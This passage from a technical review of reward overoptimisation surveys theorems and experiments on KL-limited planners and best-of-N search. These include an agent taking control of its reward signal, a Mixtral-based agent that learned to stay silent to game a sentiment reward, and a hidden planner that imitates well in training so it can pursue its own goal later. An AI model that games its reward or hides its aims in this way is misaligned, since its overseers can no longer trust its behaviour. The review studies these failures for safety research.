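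Δ does not depend on how the demonstrators behaved. It depends on the amount of training data only indirectly, because a longer record leaves fewer simple events that have not yet occurred, which raises K(E). The planner can follow the imitative policy until a suitable event occurs without using any of its KL budget, so the whole budget is available afterwards.

Cohen and colleagues apply this theorem to an agent that could permanently get the maximum reward by taking control of its reward signal. They assume that only unsafe strategies of this kind get near the maximum, and that the agent is clever enough to find them. Under these assumptions, only a fairly tight KL limit rules out near-maximal reward.

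### How slowly simple events run out

Proposition 2 suggests that even a long record is unlikely to contain every simple event, because the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses events of the form "step T has arrived", which first happen at step T and take about as many bits to describe as the number T. Some enormous numbers, such as 10¹⁰⁰, have very short descriptions, so a simple event of this kind is always still to come.

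The argument also holds for runs far shorter than 10¹⁰⁰ steps, which no robot will reach. There is always a power of two between step t and step 2t, and specifying it takes only its exponent, which has five binary digits at a million steps and six at a trillion, plus a fixed overhead. Lengthening the record from a million steps to a trillion therefore adds about one bit, or 0.7 nats, to this part of the total. Cohen and colleagues point to self-driving cars as a practical parallel, since their developers keep running into new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

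Replacing KL divergence with another distance can make matters worse. *Total variation distance* measures how much probability has moved, regardless of which actions gain or lose it. With a limit of 0.1, a planner can cover its camera in 10% of runs even if its default policy never does. A finite KL divergence at least prevents the planner from taking actions that have zero probability under the default policy. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, only the actions that are best by the search target gain probability, even when the default policy is the trusted person's own.

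Quantilizing over whole lifetimes or limiting the chi-squared divergence would keep the power-cut program much rarer than a KL limit does. But both methods still depend on how little weight the imitator gives the program, even though the person it imitates would never behave that way.

### How far the theorem reaches

Solomonoff induction is very different from a trained network, but Cohen and colleagues argue that it formalises extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure is a warning about learning systems as they become more careful. That is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but the theorem can't establish whether a network trained on finite data would give these strange continuations much less weight than the ideal imitator does, or much more.

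The theorem's bound on the switch is constant but not necessarily small. If the extra code took 1,000 bits (125 bytes), the bound would be 693 nats, while the language-model experiment in the same paper used budgets of 10 and 20 nats. A real switch could need far fewer nats than the bound, but the theorem doesn't show that 20 would be enough.

Another objection is that the theorem proves only that a near-optimal policy exists within the KL budget. That is enough for a planner that finds the best policy within this budget, because its policy must score at least as well as π*. If every policy with a near-maximal score is harmful, the planner's policy will be harmful too. Ordinary training isn't guaranteed to find the best policy, so whether it finds one like π* is an empirical question.

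### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument on the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model that only predicts text. In the task, a teacher chats with a student. The trained agent writes the teacher's lines, and Mixtral writes the student's. Mixtral is also the default policy for the teacher's lines. After each student reply, a small classifier, DistilBERT, rates how positive the reply sounds from 0 to 1, and the agent receives that rating as its reward. The chat ends at 256 tokens (word pieces).

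The agent is a small network that reads Mixtral's internal activations and adjusts its probabilities for the next token. Developers usually penalize such an agent in proportion to its KL divergence, but the researchers couldn't get this to work. Once the agent found a high-scoring strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, and when the penalty was large enough to prevent this, the agent never learned anything. Instead, they gave it a KL budget for the whole chat, which it could divide among tokens however it chose. They raised the budget from zero to its final value over the first 3 million of 6 million training steps. Three runs had a final budget of 20 nats and four had 10. The researchers discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its agent collected much less reward than the others.

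With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student answered silence with silence, and an empty reply counts as neutral, which earns 0.5. A cheerful reply could earn up to 1, but it uses far more of the 256 tokens. The agent used a large part of its KL budget in the first few replies. Once the transcript contained some empty lines, Mixtral predicted more of them, so staying silent added almost no further KL divergence, much as in the power-cut example. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more exchanges, which again used KL budget only once. A budget of 10 nats was too small for single spacing or reliable silence, but the agent still used nearly all of it to move towards silence, with moderate success.

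The researchers then retrained the agents on chats of 512 tokens with the same total budget. The share of empty teacher lines stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20, even though the divergence per token had halved. A designer who watched only the per-token figure would have expected the agent to behave more like Mixtral.

They also had another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compare pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose the agent with the larger budget.

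| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 nats against Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

A policy that always does something its default policy does once in 22,000 runs diverges from that default by 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 recorded conversations has a teacher who keeps saying nothing in reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they're right, the agent is more than 10 nats from the people who produced the data while staying within 10 nats of Mixtral. They didn't examine the data, so this is a guess. Mixtral's training text could include blank templates and damaged transcripts, which would make silent dialogues more common there than in real classrooms. Ten nats is also a looser limit than it sounds, since best-of-N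 would need about 60,000 drafts of the whole chat to move that far.

The experiment is good evidence that a predictor of human text gives simple behaviour enough probability for training to exploit, and that continuing such behaviour adds little KL divergence. It doesn't test the claim that near-optimal behaviour is simple because search is simple, since silence is simple anyway, as the paper acknowledges. The forum post *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base* reaches a similar view by intuition, arguing that a KL term keeps sentences sounding natural but still lets a model write fluent paragraphs that lead up to blatant gaming of its reward.

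### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a different default policy, the imitator from Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda's *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). It keeps a set of plausible explanations of the person's behaviour. An explanation belongs to the set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the explanations ranked above it. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any explanation in the set assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the person what to do.

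Suppose three plausible explanations give cleaning a probability of 1, 0.99 and 0.9, and covering the camera a probability of 0, 0.01 and 0.1. The imitator then cleans with probability 0.9, never covers the camera, and asks with probability 0.1. If the set of explanations includes both programs from the earlier example, then after the first power cut the imitator would give cleaning and covering zero probability, so it would always ask.

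This repairs the direction of closeness. If the true explanation is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. Writing $\nu_\alpha$ for the imitator, it follows that

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\nu_\alpha)\;\ge\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$$

so a planner within some budget of the imitator is within the same budget of the person. If the person never covers the camera, no planner with a finite divergence from the imitator does either. The true explanation stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that α is smaller than δ times its prior weight.

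Cohen and colleagues could not test the idea in 2024 because nobody knew how to approximate the imitator with a feasible amount of computation. Several separately trained networks could stand in for the set of explanations. But where mistakes could be catastrophic, Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this without a strong argument that the networks cover every serious possibility.

The number of requests is another concern. The theory guarantees that the cubes of the asking probabilities, added up over all time, have a finite sum. The number of occasions on which the imitator asks with a probability of 10% or more is therefore at most 1,000 times that sum, but the sum may be enormous. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post that introduced the method, a commenter described a hard case with N explanations, only one of which is correct. At one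 unknown decision, all the wrong explanations predict the same disastrous action. At each of the other decisions, a single wrong explanation makes a different prediction from the rest. The imitator can't tell which decision is dangerous, so it has to ask at all N, and for a realistic model of a person N would be astronomically large.

Cohen accepted that his bound is no better than this but called the case preposterous in practice, because ordinary data would quickly eliminate most wrong explanations. The important quantity is then the weight of explanations that predict perfectly until a chosen moment, relative to the weight of the correct one. A commenter thought this ratio could well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would make the method hopeless. The commenter also noted that efficient learning algorithms tend to run one hypothesis at a time, so comparing many could take a lot of computation. Waiting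 for an answer may also be unsafe, the commenter added, if many systems stop at the same moment.

Caution also limits performance. A person may recognise a cure for a disease without being able to predict the steps that lead to it, and an imitator that drops every doubtful step would drop many of those steps. Cohen and colleagues expect "decently superhuman" performance at best. Cohen and Hutter's earlier *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) keeps a search target but makes the agent pessimistic about its consequences. They prove that this agent's performance at least approaches its human mentor's, while it asks the mentor for help less and less often. Apart from a toy example, they argue only informally that it would do significantly better than the mentor.

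### Whether an imitation is benign to begin with

A separate dispute is about running the imitation alone, without a planner. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that good training would push against an imitator gaining total control over humanity and then letting everyone die. No human has ever gained such control, so an imitator that did this would be easy to tell apart from a person. Their claim is only about extinction, and an accurate imitation of people could still lie, make mistakes or damage property.

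David Krueger had raised the opposite worry in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). Human decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible learner that favours simple explanations should learn a planning process. It probably won't learn exactly the right one. For instance, if the person plans a limited number of steps ahead, the learner might learn the same process without the limit.

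Suppose the camera robot's demonstrator pursues the faulty camera target but looks only five steps ahead, and all the records come from rooms where the lens is out of reach. In those rooms, a five-step planner and an unlimited planner would both clean all the time. The unlimited planner may even be simpler, because it doesn't need a number for its horizon. The first time the lens is within reach, the five-step planner keeps cleaning, while the unlimited planner covers the lens. Krueger was very unsure how serious the problem is. He noted that an approximate imitation might be good enough and that designers could restrict the learner to models that don't plan.

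Cohen and Hutter answer that a learner's model has to fit all of its data. A few records of the demonstrator cleaning with the lens within reach would rule out the unlimited planner. A model in which people act like people in most situations but optimally in a few would be oddly complicated, and even the most painstaking human work looks nothing like seizing control of the world to be sure of success. This argument is convincing when the data include opportunities that people passed up, but much less so for opportunities that no one has ever had.

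The order of learning could also matter. A network might learn that people plan before it learns how limited their planning is, which would make a half-trained imitator more dangerous than a finished one. Cohen and Hutter argue that an advanced learning algorithm will probably make a small change if it leads to a better explanation. Their argument gives more reason to trust a finished imitator than a half-trained one.

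They also consider the possibility that a planner hidden inside the network imitates well during training so that it can pursue its own goal later. They argue that, during training, the planner's only useful contribution would be to approve the output of the part that does the imitating. A constant "yes" would work equally well, so training should gradually remove the planner. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive and that it depends on the network's architecture, since parts of a network can share parameters.

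Cohen's defence of imitation is consistent with Theorem 1, in which the imitator keeps some weight on programs that start optimising after a new event. A policy sampled from the imitator follows such a program only as often as its weight implies, about once in a million runs in the power-cut example, but a planner that searches for high scores can make it happen every time. One can therefore trust an imitation and still distrust a strong planner that stays within a KL budget of it. How much a one-in-a-million chance matters depends on how many copies are running. If a million copies of the imitator went through their first power cut, we would expect about one to cover its camera.

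## Experiments with explicit planners in control and games

The theorems do not establish how much harm an ordinary planner does with the kind of target that people actually give it. Bakshi and Bose tested this with their simulated robots. The planner scores 256 plans around a cloned policy with a reward model learned from preference labels, and it uses the simulator itself to predict each plan's result. The dynamics model is therefore exact, so any difference between planning with the learned reward and planning with the true one comes from the reward.

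### Harder search on a learned reward

Two of the three robots walk, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper. Crowd workers compared 2,000 pairs of clips for each and agreed with the true reward on 73% of pairs for HalfCheetah and 64% for Hopper. The third robot is an arm that opens a drawer, slides a plate or opens a window, and its cloned policy imitates 10 scripted demonstrations. A program produced most of the arm's labels by ranking pairs by true return with deliberate noise, and it ranked 86% to 88% of them correctly. The two researchers also labelled several hundred pairs themselves, watching the clips side by side in random order and choosing one clip or "can't tell".

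The table shows average true returns. For the arm, it also shows the number of successful runs in brackets. Gentle search uses a temperature of 3. Hard search uses 0.01, which comes close to picking the single best plan.

| | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 synthetic labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloned policy | 412 | 502 | 898 (10/10) | 898 (10/10) | 1,111 (10/10) |
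| Equal weight on all proposals | 233 | 418 | 852 (10/10) | 852 (10/10) | 1,051 (10/10) |
| Learned reward, gentle search | 480 | 468 | 707 (18/20) | 851 (20/20) | 950 (20/20) |
| Learned reward, hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 (11/20) | 216 (0/20) | 436 (15/20) |
| True reward, hard search | 980 | 396 | 1,090 (10/10) | 1,090 (10/10) | 1,139 (10/10) |

The starkest result came from the drawer task with human labels. The cloned policy opened the drawer in 10 of 10 runs and gentle search in 20 of 20, but hard search failed in all 20 runs at every temperature of 0.1 or lower. One of the two researchers supplied the 300 labels used in these runs, and using 500 labels from both did no better. With the true reward, the same hard search beat the cloned policy, so searching hard was not harmful in itself.

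On HalfCheetah, harder search lowered the return from 480 to 262 with the learned reward and raised it from 884 to 980 with the true one. The fall to 262 is far larger than the standard errors. The cloned policy averaged 412 with a standard error of 114, so the data don't clearly show that gentle search beat it or that hard search fell below it.

The Hopper results provide little evidence about the learned reward, because harder search also hurt the planner that used the true reward. Its return fell from 575 to 396, a bigger drop than with the learned reward (468 to 356). With the true reward, the robot fell over before the end of most runs. The planner looks only 20 steps ahead and has no leaf value, so its search couldn't predict the fall.

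The harm also occurred when a dynamics model learned from recorded data replaced the exact simulator. With this model, hard search on the true reward still beat the cloned policy, with returns of 688 on HalfCheetah and 1,013 on the drawer. On the learned reward, harder search lowered the return from 377 to 255 on HalfCheetah and from 842 to 650 on the drawer. A reward model that used camera images did even worse on the drawer, which hard search opened in 1 of 10 runs.

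Bakshi and Bose also tried best-of-N with no lookahead. They made the candidates by adding noise to the cloned policy's next action, then used a reward model trained on 500 synthetic comparisons to pick one. Taking a single noisy action at each step scored 755 on the drawer task and 878 on the plate task. Using the reward model to pick from 16 candidates lowered the scores to 530 and 375. When they trained the reward model on 2,000 comparisons, best-of-N beat a single noisy action for every N they tried.

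### Why high accuracy gave no warning

The reward model trained on one researcher's drawer labels had the highest held-out accuracy in the study, 0.97, but it was also the worst planning target. The accuracy figure is rough because the held-out set contained only 30 comparisons, a tenth of the 300 pairs. Even so, a larger sample of the same kind would probably not have revealed the problem.

Held-out pairs come from recorded behaviour. The arm's recordings ranged from clean runs to very noisy ones, so many comparisons are easy, but the planner has to choose among 256 variations of a single plan. For the drawer model with 500 synthetic labels, held-out accuracy was 0.88, but the correlation between learned and true returns across the planner's proposals was 0.07. Hopper's reward model had a correlation of only 0.08 with the true reward at individual steps in its labelled data, but 0.66 across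 the planner's proposals.

A rough calculation shows why a correlation of 0.07 between score and true return is too low. If returns are roughly normally distributed, the highest-scoring of 256 plans scores 2.8 standard deviations above average, but its true return is only 0.07 × 2.8, or about 0.2, standard deviations above average. The planner proposes plans by adding noise to the cloned plan, and on most tasks the noise lowers true return by 0.7 to 2.2 standard deviations. Gentle search averages many proposals, so much of the noise cancels. Hard search executes something close to a single noisy plan, and the 0.2 it gains by choosing a high-scoring one is too small to make up for the noise.

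In the window-opening task, by contrast, the noise caused a loss of only 0.33 standard deviations, and choosing well gained 0.7 to 1.0. The return rose from 295 without search to between 375 and 392 with hard search, regardless of the number of labels. Most states in this task lay outside the labelled data even without search, so unfamiliar states alone don't make a reward model exploitable.

A more specific weakness of the human drawer labels was that the researcher had answered "can't tell" for 55 of the 300 pairs. When Bakshi and Bose ordered all 300 by true return instead, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs, and it did equally well after they dropped 55 pairs at random. When they dropped the 55 "can't tell" pairs and ordered the rest correctly, hard search never opened the drawer. These close pairs mattered because the planner mostly chooses between plans that look alike, and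 the accuracy of the labels on the decided pairs gives no information about the close ones.

Human labels aren't worse in general. On the plate task, hard search earned 1,066 with human labels and 499 with synthetic labels for the same pairs, although adding the second researcher's labels lowered the first figure to 681.

### How the return fell

With synthetic drawer labels, the arm moved to a corner of its workspace that it had never visited in the data and stayed there. The reward model's estimate of the whole episode rose sharply while the true return fell, which fits an extremal failure. With human labels, the arm made its pulling motion about 10 cm short of the handle, and the reward model's estimate fell along with the true return, as it did on the plate task. Bakshi and Bose interpret this second pattern as the optimizer's curse.

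They also separated the gains and losses from the planner's choices within the 20-step lookahead from what happened later. Over a drawer episode, the choices lost 151 points with 500 synthetic labels and 373 points with human labels, but gained 632 points with the true reward. On the plate task, the choices gained points within the lookahead, and the loss came afterwards. A rule that makes each choice safe, as the chi-squared theorem does when the error's spread is known, would not remove that later loss.

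Within each task, the change in true return depended mostly on how far the planner's weights had moved from equal weights. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the results lay near a curve

$$\Delta J = a\,d - b\,d^2$$

The return peaked at a distance d of about 1.2 for HalfCheetah and 1.0 for Hopper. A distance of 1.2 is 1.4 nats, equivalent to putting equal weight on the best 61 of the 256 plans, so the search that gave the highest return was quite mild. With 500 labels, a was negative for the drawer and the plate, and any amount of search lowered the return.

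The drawer's curve rose with more labels, and *a* became positive at about 1,200. With 2,000 labels, harder search raised the drawer's return from 899 to 948, but it still cut the plate's return from 977 to 319. A label count that is enough for the drawer may therefore not be enough for another task.

### What the remedies achieved

The next table compares several remedies under hard search or with a temperature that the planner adjusts. The cautious score is the average of five reward models' scores minus one standard deviation. "Linear weights" refers to the chi-squared rule.

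| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 synthetic | Drawer, 300 human | Plate, 500 synthetic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No remedy | 262 | 356 | 504 (11/20) | 216 (0/20) | 436 (15/20) |
| Linear weights, one reward model | 364 | 303 | 480 (5/10) | 211 (0/10) | 448 (7/10) |
| Linear weights, average of five | 485 | 448 | 538 (6/10) | 219 (0/10) | 360 (7/10) |
| Cautious score | 295 | 374 | 801 (10/10) | 261 (1/10) | 406 (8/10) |
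| Automatic temperature | 521 | 569 | 650 (7/10) | 262 (0/10) | 662 (10/10) |
| Calibrated stopping rule | 357 | 539 | 840 (50/50) | 852 (50/50) | 959 (50/50) |

The cautious score helped most where the arm had moved into unfamiliar states, because the five reward models disagreed about those states and the penalty was therefore large. The score helped little on the plate or with human labels, where the models made the same mistakes and so agreed with one another. Their disagreement understated the true error by a factor of up to 2.8.

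When given the true error spread, the chi-squared rule worked as its theorem predicts. It lost at none of the 2,042 tested states and gained between 0.05 and 0.53 standard deviations on average. Ordinary hard search gained more on average in 10 of 13 settings, but it lost between 1.6 and 8.0 standard deviations at its worst state. A robot that replans at every step has many chances to reach such a state.

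A real planner has to estimate that spread. The calibrated version takes 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals, has someone rank the two proposals in each pair, and measures the share c of pairs that the reward model ranks the same way. It then estimates the correlation as sin(π(c − ½)). If the model agrees with the person on 60 of the 100 pairs, the estimate is 0.31, and the rule allows very little search. If it agrees on 50 or fewer, the planner stops searching.

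This remedy was the safest, partly because it did so little. With human drawer labels, it never searched, which is why its result of 852 equals the one for equal weights. The cloned policy alone outperformed the calibrated planner on all three arm settings in the table, so a designer with these reward models and an arm that already worked would have done best to leave the planner off.

The rankings for this calibration came from the true return, which a deployed robot doesn't have. When the researcher who had labelled the drawer data also ranked the 100 pairs, the rule relied too heavily on the reward model, and the robot opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other researcher's rankings, the robot opened it in all 10. Both researchers had called about 70% of the pairs ties, so the pairs that counted were mostly easy ones. After a correction for the ties, the robot also succeeded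 in all 10 runs with the first researcher's rankings.

Labelling the planner's own behaviour helped more than any change to the weights. When Bakshi and Bose used 250 of 500 synthetic drawer labels for this, hard search scored 834 instead of 504. With the cautious score, it reached 975, above the cloned policy's 898.

A stronger planner, the cross-entropy method, made the results worse. It repeatedly draws new proposals around the best ones so far. With the true reward it was the best optimiser in the study, but with the learned reward it scored 68 on the plate task and never succeeded. That version included a bonus for uncertainty, but performance also collapsed without the bonus.

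All of these results come from a preprint submitted to an IEEE engineering journal or conference. The robots are simulated, the reward models are small networks, most results average 10 runs, and the human drawer and plate labels come from the two researchers. They disclose that they used Claude, Anthropic's language model, for the literature search, experiment code, figures, derivations and writing, and say they reviewed everything. The main derivations are short enough to check by hand. The experiments need an independent rerun, which would require the promised code release.

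### Wrong values and wrong models

A planner can also lead an agent from a good default policy to a worse one even when the reward is correct. Hamrick and colleagues ran experiments in which the game score was both the search target and the true objective. When they replaced the tree search in trained MuZero agents with breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn and ignores the policy prior, performance collapsed with any amount of search.

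Performance collapsed even when the planner used the true simulator, so the errors had to come from the learned value function. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, which has five actions, five simulations are enough to try each action once. An agent that then took the action with the highest value did much worse than the policy prior without search. This is probably because the value function was trained on states that the agent's policy reached, so its estimates were worst for actions the policy rarely took. Breadth-first search considers those actions equally with the rest, so it favors actions whose values are overestimated. *Improve Agents without Retraining* (2021) addresses this mismatch with an off-policy correction, which adjusts values learned under one policy when search uses them to evaluate another.

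Tree search with the prior was much safer but gained little at test time. It scored about 7 percentage points more than the same agents without search, and raising the budget to 625 simulations lowered the median score to about 5 points below its level at the usual setting. In a maze game with unseen mazes, returns began to fall at about 125 simulations with the learned dynamics model and at 3,125 with the true simulator. A better model delayed the decline, but errors in the values and the prior still caused returns to fall.

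Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show that search can fail even when both the dynamics model and the value function are perfect. Their example is a chain of states in which one of ten actions leads forward and the other nine lead to a permanent dead end. A planner draws 1,000 random plans and keeps the best. With plans of 3 steps, the chance that any of them avoids the dead end is

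$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{10^3}\right)^{1000}\approx 0.63$$

With 10-step plans, the probability is about one in ten million. The planner fails because it almost never samples a good plan, not because it exploits an error. Acting on the value function without search would have solved the task. Sampling plans from a good default policy would also solve it. If the policy moved forward with probability 0.9 at each step, about a third of its 10-step plans would stay on the chain.

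Chang and colleagues found a different failure when they added a planner with 3 steps of lookahead to MR.Q, a learning algorithm that trains a dynamics model but acts without search. Performance fell on 16 of 17 control tasks. The same planner improved a similar algorithm, TD-MPC2, on 12 of the 17, although the two algorithms' dynamics models were about equally accurate.

They trace the harm to the value function. During training, the planner chose the actions that the robot carried out, but the value function was trained to evaluate the actions of a separate policy network. The training data included little about what that network would do in the states the planner reached, and the value function overestimated the results. The planner then favored actions with overestimated values. Because search shaped the training data, this differs somewhat from adding a planner to a finished policy.

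Using the lowest estimate from ten value functions largely fixed this. On one set of tasks, where 1 is the score of an older algorithm, MR.Q scored 1.46 without search, 0.67 with the added planner, and 1.54 with the planner and the ten value functions. On a set of simulated humanoid tasks with hands, the three scores were 0.31, 0.38 and 0.58. On a third set, search still lowered the score, from 0.84 to 0.65 with the planner alone and to 0.81 with the ten value functions added. Taking the lowest estimate probably worked better here than the cautious score did against the human drawer labels because the value functions' mistakes differed more from one another.

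How much errors in a dynamics model harm planning depends on which parts of the state they affect. In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) built a small grid world in which an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Half of the state is distractions, such as a bit that flips at every step. They added noise to an otherwise perfect model, and a planner searched all 256 sequences of four moves. When the noise was mainly on the relevant half, the agent succeeded in 37% of runs. When almost exactly the same total error was all on the distractions, it succeeded in 97%, as often as with the perfect model.

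Relevant noise hurt their planner more at greater depths, while noise on the distractions was harmless at every depth. The planner rounds each predicted position to the nearest cell, which removes small errors, but errors add up over the steps of a plan. If the noise in one coordinate has a standard deviation of a quarter of a cell per step, that coordinate lands in the wrong cell about 5% of the time after one step. After four steps, the standard deviation is half a cell, and the coordinate lands in the wrong cell about 32% of the time.

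Averages also hid rare errors. Wang and colleagues trained one model on random moves, which included very few key pickups. Its average error was small, but it never learned that picking up the key lets the agent open the door. It therefore predicted that every plan through the door would fail, and the agent wandered the first room without reaching the goal. As with the drawer model's 0.97, an average that was accurate for the recorded data was useless for the decision. The depth results come from one small world where the planner had exact leaf values, so the numbers would not carry over to a real robot, but errors should accumulate in the same way.

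A planner could shorten its lookahead only where its model is poor. Xiao, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019), using a maze where the model was perfect in three rooms and completely wrong in the fourth. Learning with a fixed lookahead diverged, but learning with a lookahead that shrank in the fourth room beat learning without a model. They used lookahead to produce training targets rather than to choose actions, so the result is only indirect evidence about planners.

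### Search anchored to human play

In board games, a planner can search for wins while staying close to human play. Jacob and colleagues ran tree search, with 50 simulations per move, on top of networks that imitate human players. For chess they used Maia, a family of networks that each imitate players of one rating, and for Go they used a network trained on professional games. The table shows how often the program's first choice matched the human's move for different values of the constant c in the PUCT formula. A lower c lets the search move further from the human prior.

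| Players | No search | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.2% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 49.5% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4% | 52.7% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 51.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 53.8% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.1% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 58.1% | 57.1% |

If playing like a human is the true objective and winning is the search target, every row shows the pattern of over-optimisation. A little search makes the program more human-like, because people also look ahead, and more search makes it less so. Harder search is better at predicting stronger players' moves, which suggests that these players plan more.

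The program also became much stronger, and at some settings it won more than 90% of games against the network without search while still predicting human moves better than that network did. Jacob and colleagues did not test it against people. The search target was also sound, because winning is the point of the game. These results therefore don't show that a human anchor would restrain a search with a bad target. In the robot arm experiment, the proposals also came from around the cloned policy, but the drawer still stayed shut.

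Diplomacy is a harder test because seven players move at once and have to cooperate as well as compete. In the version without messages, piKL-HedgeBot samples up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player from a network that imitates people. It searches one turn ahead for policies that are good responses to one another, scoring the results with a value network trained on human games. Each player's score includes a penalty of λ times the KL divergence of their policy from the imitation network's policy.

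With λ at 0.1, the program predicted human orders about as well as the imitation alone and scored 1.4 times as much against copies of it. With λ at 0.001, it beat search without a penalty by about 5% in score and 6% in predicting human orders. In games among eight different programs, where an average player would score 14.3%, the version with λ at 0.001 scored 32.9%, an otherwise similar search without the penalty scored 31.3%, and the imitation scored 7.9%. The two search scores differ by 1.6 points and each has a standard error of 0.7 points, so the penalty probably made the program slightly stronger, and there is no sign that it made it weaker.

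A program that learns without human games can mispredict the other players. DORA learned Diplomacy by playing against itself, and it predicted only 29.1% of human orders in the tests by Jacob and colleagues. According to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), DORA was superhuman in a two-player version of the game, but it plays the full game poorly with anyone except copies of itself. For a planner in such a game, the other players are part of the dynamics, and DORA had trained only against its own style of play. The penalty in piKL-HedgeBot applies to all seven players, so it also keeps the program's predictions of its opponents close to human play.

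## Experiments with search over sampled answers and actions

A language model can also be a default policy, and best-of-N is a common way to search over its answers. The scorer is often a reward model trained on people's preferences, so this search has the same weakness as the robot planners with learned rewards. Measuring the damage is harder here because someone has to judge how good thousands of answers are.

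### Overoptimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true objective. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used 90,000 of these pairs to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, then used each smaller model as the target for optimising a GPT-3 model already trained on human demonstrations to follow instructions.

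They optimised in two ways, by best-of-N and by reinforcement learning, and plotted the gold score against $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. With the default policy's gold score set to zero, the curves that fitted best were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

with separate values of α and β for each method. Bakshi and Bose later fitted the best-of-N form to their robots.

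The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β. Since KL divergence is d², the gain disappears at four times the divergence of the peak. If the gold score peaked at best-of-32, which is 2.5 nats, the gain would disappear only at 10 nats, or about best-of-60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested up to N = 60,000 and found that it predicted the results correctly.

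Larger reward models gave higher gold scores and a smaller β. In reinforcement learning, only β fell with size, while α stayed about the same. The gold score there peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, so even a modest fall in β moves the peak to a much larger $d$. Gao and colleagues interpret β mainly as extremal failure, in which the policy moves beyond the answers that the reward model learned from. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were hardly better than chance.

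A stronger default policy did not exploit the target more. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a better gold score than one with 1.2 billion and improved less, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The comparison covered only these two sizes.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same change in score, so a KL budget that is safe for one method may not suit the other. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, and didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

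The gold model also makes the experiment easier than real life, because it leaves out the gap between what people choose when they label answers and what they want. The small models and the gold model are also similar networks and may share errors that a person would notice.

### Finding the peak

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies how to stop strengthening selection at the point where the true reward peaks. The paper defines *inference-time reward hacking* as what happens when stronger selection lowers the true reward while the target score and the KL divergence keep rising.

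Let u be an answer's rank by target score, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and let r(u) be the average true reward of answers at that rank. Best-of-N picks rank u with density $Nu^{N-1}$, and integrating by parts gives

$$\frac{d}{dN}\,\mathbb{E}[r]=\int_0^1 r'(u)\,u^N\ln\frac1u\,du$$

As N grows, the factor $u^N$ puts more weight on the top ranks, so the effect of a larger N increasingly depends on whether the true reward rises or falls among the highest-scoring answers.

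Suppose the search target matches the true reward for the bottom 95% of answers, where r(u) = u, but the true reward falls linearly from 0.95 to 0 across the top 5%.

| Answers drawn, N | Chance of picking from the misjudged 5% | Average true reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 0.48 |
| 6 | 26% | 0.72 |
| 25 | 72% | 0.53 |
| 31 | 80% | 0.47 |
| 50 | 92% | 0.34 |

Best-of-6 is the best setting, and from N = 31 the search does worse than the default policy.

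The average true reward has at most one turning point as N grows if r(u) changes direction at most once, as in the table. The average can then rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that there is at most one turning point for any true reward, but this is false for $r(u)=u-0.8u^5+0.4u^{50}$, where the average rises to 0.47 at N = 4, falls to 0.43 at N = 20 and rises to 0.58 at N = 1,000.

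Their algorithm, HedgeTune, uses a sample of answers with both target scores and true scores to calculate where the derivative is zero. It can tune N or the temperature of *soft best-of-N*, which draws N answers and picks one at random, favoring those with higher scores. At the best temperature, the true reward and the target rank have zero covariance, the same kind of condition that Bakshi and Bose derived. A third method draws a random number of answers, one plus a Poisson variable, and keeps the best. If the target scores are uniformly distributed, it comes within 0.007 nats of the exponentially tilted policy with the same average target score.

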